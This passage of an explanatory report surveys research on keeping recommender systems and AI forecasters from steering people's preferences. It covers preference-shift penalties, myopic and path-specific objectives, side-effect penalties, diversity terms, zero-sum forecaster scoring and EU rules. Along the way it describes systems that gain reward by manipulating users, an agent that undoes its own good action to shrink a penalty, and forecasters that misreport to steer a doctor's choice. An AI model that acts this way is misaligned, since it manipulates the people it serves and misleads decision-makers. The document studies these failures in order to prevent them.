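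| Preferences used to judge the choices | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty got the most engagement and moved users furthest. Myopic training moved them in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty kept long-horizon training much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but a drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which would matter to a commercial platform.

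The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the combined score, so the rise in that score from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Its choices also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they had at the time (5.28).

For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders on the learned model of users. The method still worked. Judged by the users' true preferences, the combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

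The learned model was worse at measuring how far a recommender had shifted people's preferences. For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table, the true gap between engagement on current preferences and on random-feed preferences was 8.58, but the model estimated 3.53. A platform relying on the model would still have ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but its estimate of the gap would have been less than half the true value. The training logs were also unusually helpful, because the recommenders that produced them had chosen lists largely at random.

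### Which preferences to protect

The method depends on the choice model that designers supply. If people click on politics mainly because it is at the top of the list, and the choice model ignores position, the method will overestimate how much they like politics. Carroll and colleagues found that moderate errors in the choice model did little harm to the estimates, but larger errors made them worse. Such errors also tended to worsen predictions of users' choices, which a real platform could check.

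The random feed is a questionable model of natural change, since people without a recommender don't find things at random. Carroll and colleagues propose it as a way to approximate the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. It also isn't neutral, because if people come to like whatever they see, a random feed makes their tastes alike, and a recommender that helped someone keep an unusual taste would be penalized.

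Using initial preferences has the opposite problem of rewarding a system for keeping people as they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. A system that learns Bob's preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories will never show him one. If it learns his preferences after he has become a believer, its best policy is to keep him believing, and to win him back if he loses interest. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

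Judging a system by natural preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Left alone, he never tries, so his natural preferences continue to favor poetry. An assistant that serves those preferences will push him to become a poet, and he will come to wish he weren't one.

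The 2024 paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

### Shorter horizons

Myopic training removes the reward for changes whose benefits come later. In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points at the first step, while he still dislikes them, and gains 100 at every later step. The total is positive only over three steps or more, so a system trained on one or two steps isn't rewarded for it overall.

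Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the platform later. A myopic recommender always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

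Myopic recommenders were long the norm, so real users have plenty of experience with them, but they weren't made myopic to prevent steering. The trend is toward training for long-term engagement. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine myopic training with an overseer's judgment of which actions will be useful later. They intend the method for future AI agents and don't recommend it for today's systems, and they say it guarantees nothing.

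### Leaving preferences out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but stop a system from getting credit for the effects of changing people. They call a part of the environment delicate if designers can't easily say what they want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Users' preferences are their main example. A recommendation can lead to later clicks in two ways:

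```
recommendation ──► loyalty to the site ──► later clicks
      │                                         ▲
      └─────────► users' preferences ───────────┘
```

Ordinary training rewards both. A path-specific objective rewards only the upper path. It scores a recommendation *a* by the clicks it would get if preferences developed as they would have under some default recommendation *b*:

score(*a*) = E[clicks, given *a* and the preferences that *b* would have produced]

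Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them, but a path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

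They then returned to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training chose which recommenders to copy. The path-specific versions ranked recommenders by the clicks they would have gotten if users had baseline preferences. The researchers tried three baselines: users' starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would produce, and preferences that slowly shift further toward each user's favorite topic.

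Over 100 runs, all three reduced the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the change at first but eventually increased it because it made the recommenders more accurate.

The score would be hard to calculate on a real platform. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect of one path, so designers need a good simulation or further assumptions. They also have to measure preferences and decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

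### Drift without an incentive

Removing the incentive slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes preferences faster because it keeps showing each user the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that a path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also note that if the content that most interests people given their current views happens to radicalize them, a recommender trained only to interest them will radicalize them anyway. To prevent this, a designer has to watch for the change in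 views or penalize it.

### Comparing outcomes with inaction

Research on side effects has examined such penalties in more detail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward at each step:

*r* − β*d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. They tested different baselines in small grid worlds, with 20 runs for each version.

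In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the customer's meal counts as a departure from it. With two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent the meal. A penalty based on a user's initial preferences could cause a similar problem in a recommender. If a teenager began to lose interest in a childhood hobby, the recommender would have an incentive to revive that interest.

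Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But in a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off the end. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the rescue counts as a departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An app rewarded for helping someone quit smoking could likewise reduce its penalty by getting them to smoke again.

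Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then projecting both outcomes forward to include delayed effects. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. They point out that inaction can still be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee the agent spills in the car. It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a recommender, since even a blank page or yesterday's list could affect users.

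Their preferred distance measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. In its simplest form, if 8 of 10 states would be reachable after inaction but only 5 of those 8 after an action, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty would discourage an agent from permanently freezing a bouncing box, which makes the world more predictable by removing possibilities. It would not register a reader who could go back to sport at any time but never does. Calculating it also requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds.

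### Variety in the ranking

A platform can also change the list without modeling how users change. A diversity term lowers the score of a list whose items are too similar. Suppose an app has to show two of three articles. Two are on politics, with click probabilities of 30% and 28%, and one is on sport, with 22%. The two politics articles have the highest expected total, 0.58 clicks. If the app subtracts 0.10 for a pair on the same topic, their score falls to 0.48, and the pair with the highest score is now the 30% politics article and the sport article, at 0.52. The app gives up 0.06 expected clicks, or about 10%. The real loss would be smaller if people who had just read one politics article were less likely to want another.

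In the Spotify podcast experiment, the group without personalized suggestions streamed about 22% fewer podcasts, which gives a rough idea of how much variety can reduce listening. That group had no personalization on the shelf at all, so adding a diversity term to a personalized ranking could reduce listening much less. If variety keeps people subscribed, that could even make up for the loss.

Platforms have used diversity methods with real users. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Wilhelm and colleagues (2018) on diversified recommendations at YouTube as evidence that simple changes in content affect behavior. But a varied list doesn't guarantee varied behavior, because users can ignore everything on it except their favorite topic.

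### Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by making outcomes more certain. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) removes this gain by rewarding forecasters only for beating one another. The method is for a decision-maker who asks forecasters what would happen under each available action and then picks one.

Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor will choose whichever is forecast to cure more patients. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A and has an expected score of −1 bit. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.81. Othman and Sandholm, who devised these numbers, proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can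 guarantee that the decision-maker picks the best action.

Hudson uses two or more forecasters and gives each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ) over the other forecasters

The doctor believes the more favorable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster claims 20% for A and the other honestly reports 50%, the doctor still chooses A, and the first forecaster expects to lose by 0.32 bits. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever treatment the doctor chooses. An outcome that is easier to predict would raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the doctor toward it.

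Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the doctor picks the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules, in which one forecaster's gain is always the others' loss, can achieve this. Forecasts for actions the doctor rejects can still be somewhat inaccurate, unless the doctor sometimes chooses at random.

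In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that rewarded them for influencing the decision-maker's choice of action. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the chosen action, because the models steered the choice toward predictable actions, but their forecasts across all actions got worse. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

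The theorems assume that all forecasters have the same information. A forecaster that has better information than its rivals about one treatment can expect to beat them whenever the doctor chooses it, so it has an incentive to promote that treatment. Hudson's models made slightly different forecasts, and these stayed honest, but this was a mild test. The list of actions must also cover every way a forecast could affect the outcome. This is feasible when one doctor chooses between two treatments, but hardly so when thousands of newspaper readers each decide whether to withdraw their money from a bank.

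### Off switches and legal duties

Carroll, Farquhar, Krakovna, Hudson and their colleagues all tested their methods only in simulations. Lawmakers have focused on simpler measures, including giving users more control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026) see significant advances in the proposal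 but think parts of the text need clarification or substantial improvement.

Rules on addictive design address how hard it is to stop using a product, not whether the product changes what people want. An off switch may also come too late, as the experiment on X suggests.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a more optimistic theoretical model, in which users can limit how far a recommender shifts their opinions. A user who gradually stops using the recommender returns to their original opinion, but in the long run gets nothing from the service. A user who cuts back only as far as necessary can keep the drift below a chosen limit and still benefit. This requires users to notice how far their opinions have moved, however, and the model assumes that an opinion returns to where it started once the recommender's influence fades.
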